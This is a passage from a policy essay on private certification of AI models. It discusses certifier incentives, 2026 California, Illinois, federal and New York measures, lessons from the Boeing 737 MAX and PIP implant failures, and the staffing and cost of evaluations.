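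which means that q must be above 10 per cent. If the government acts only after a disaster, q may be closer to 1 per cent. The government would therefore have to retest some certified models itself. If a body issued one lenient certificate a year, and the government retested one certificate in five and recognised half of the lenient ones, q would just reach 10 per cent.

The body must also believe that the government would carry out the threat. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the world's five largest accounting firms became four. Three years later, American prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four to three. A government with only four AI certifiers might also hesitate to revoke one's authority. It would at least need a plan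 for moving that certifier's clients to another, so that thousands of agents didn't lose their certified model overnight.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled these incentives mathematically in *Both Eyes Open*. They warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers may learn to behave just well enough for the amount of checking they expect, and the regulators then have little reason to invest in better checks. They recommend that governments reward regulators routinely but withhold the reward from any regulator that missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. The government would again have to find out what the regulator missed.

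An experiment also provides evidence on who should pay, although it studied pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

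An AI authority could copy this by collecting fees from M and other developers and assigning a certifier to each model. But developers could then not choose their certifier, so certifiers would no longer compete to offer cheaper or better methods. Assignment still seems worthwhile for tests of dangerous abilities, where a lenient pass could do great harm and might go unnoticed for years. M could still choose who tests its model's resistance to hidden instructions, because the government can count the purchases that go wrong.

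### What American governments have adopted

California has the law closest to a regulatory market. The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. Applicants for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. A company may pay market rates to the body that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and write procedures for suspending bodies, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

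But the law sets no outcomes for these bodies to achieve, and no developer has to use one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The agency must state publicly that it isn't endorsing any model. If someone sues M, an audit under these standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Early versions of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which would have given M a stronger reason to get a certificate and to look for a lenient certifier.

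The state's role has shrunk too. A January 2026 draft of the bill would have created a dedicated commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. *SB 813* names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source.

A second California law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that the law covers. SB 813 defines these audits as assessments of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the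 register.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gave an official cost estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for a July 2025 draft of the bill. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year and presumably pass it on to clients. The final scheme may cost less or more, but supervising a small group of auditors could be expensive.

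Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result.

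The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the audit methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

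This is an audit of the company, and the company writes much of the standard. If M grew large enough for the Act to apply, it would choose its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the auditor would check whether M followed them. M could pass with weak thresholds, or fail with a safe model, for instance by skipping an assessment it had promised. The audit is still useful because without it, outsiders would have to trust M's account of what it did. But the auditor needs only "demonstrated competence", not a state licence, so Illinois has no licence to revoke if an auditor does poor work.

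At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

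The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides what its controls should do, so a weak control could still operate as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

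The accord leaves open whether its commitments should become law. By late October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent evaluation by third parties. A new federal task force is due to report around 1 February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI.

New York has chosen a public university to test AI systems. On 10 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. SUNY (2026), the state university system, had announced the centre in January with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that researchers will test whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them. The centre will also help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according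 to The Paypers.

More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. But according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It could examine M's model after release, as any customer could, but it can't demand a version without classifiers, and it doesn't approve models.

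| Measure | What it does | Who must take part | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Approves bodies that can assess models and systems | Nobody | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Lists auditors and disciplines them | Auditors who do the audits it covers | January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits companies | Large frontier developers | Audits from January 2028 |
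| White House accord | Has companies arrange audits of their own controls | Nobody; six companies agreed | September 2026 |
| New York's centre | Tests models and helps to review safety frameworks | Nobody | November 2026 |

None of these measures would give M's model a certificate. California could eventually approve bodies with the skills to issue one, but the law does not require M to request one and offers M little benefit for doing so.

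### Two failures of delegated approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers didn't.

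MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The other failure involved fraud. The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that PIP paid to check its quality system, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced each visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

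In 2017 the EU's highest court held that, under the rules at the time, medical device certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine products, but had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU has since required them to make surprise inspections of the manufacturers they certify at least once every five years.

A certifier of AI models could easily repeat the FAA's mistake, because M's engineers will always know more about the latest changes than outsiders do. M might retrain its model after the main tests and tell only the certifier's cybersecurity team. A fingerprint of the weights would show that the model had changed, but not how much the change mattered, which is harder to judge for an AI model than for an aircraft. An engineer who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could have worked out the danger on paper, but even M's own engineers may not be able to predict what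 retraining has done.

A developer could also deceive an auditor as PIP did, particularly if the auditor mainly reads documents the developer supplies. But surprise checks are much easier with a model that M offers over the internet. A certifier can send it questions through an ordinary customer's account at any time for a few cents. TÜV Rheinland could have bought implants and sent them to a laboratory, but that would have cost more.

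After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. An authority could suspend a model on M's own service even faster. But if M had published the weights, other people's copies would keep running. Some of the harm might also be hard to trace to a model, because a criminal who used it to plan an attack would leave less obvious evidence than a crashed aircraft.

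### Access, staff and time

A certifier can test only what the developer lets it see. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. The lowest is a short audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If a certificate stated the level, M's customers could tell whether the certifier had spent a week testing through the public service or had months of access to M's internal records.

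A rough calculation suggests that testing only frontier models wouldn't require a huge workforce. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each evaluation takes eight people six weeks. The total is

10 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 person-weeks,

or about 43 full-time testers who each work 45 weeks a year. METR employed 30 people in late 2025. The size of the team and the length of the evaluation are guesses, and doubling both would quadruple the number of testers. Even so, 43 or 170 people is a realistic number for a government to pay for, although developers compete for the same specialists and can usually offer higher salaries.

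Building the tests could be a greater burden. If three private bodies each built their own version of AISI's hardest cyber range, that would take 15 months of work instead of five. A public agency could build such ranges and lend them to every certifier. Private bodies would lose some freedom to invent their own methods, but they could still compete on speed and on other tests.

Time would constrain certifiers more than staffing would. A six-week evaluation would take longer than the 30 days of early access that the June order encourages. Developers can also release a new version within a few months of the last, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra after GPT-6 Astra. A developer on that schedule could fit in a six-week evaluation by giving the certifier an early version to test, then having the certifier repeat the most important tests on the final weights.

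Governments can also make certification compulsory before there are enough certifiers. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules on medical devices and made certifiers qualify again. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, but certifiers had issued only 1,990 certificates. The EU postponed its deadlines by several years to avoid shortages of devices. Illinois has allowed roughly a year and a half for preparation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It will also need far fewer audits, since its law applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

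That threshold protects small developers from a cost that would affect them most. If an evaluation cost €500,000, a developer with €500 million in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with €5 million would spend 10 per cent. Guha and colleagues warn that AI rules can favour powerful incumbents and reduce competition. But a small developer can also release a dangerous model, so exempting every small firm could leave dangerous models uncertified. It would be better to start with a cheap automated test of each model and require the full evaluation only for models that showed signs of dangerous abilities, with the public agency paying if the developer was small.

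Firms that only build agents should pay much less, since they can rely on M's certificate and test only their own instructions. If they had to repeat M's entire evaluation, only large firms could afford to build agents, even for simple jobs like refunding a pair of boots.
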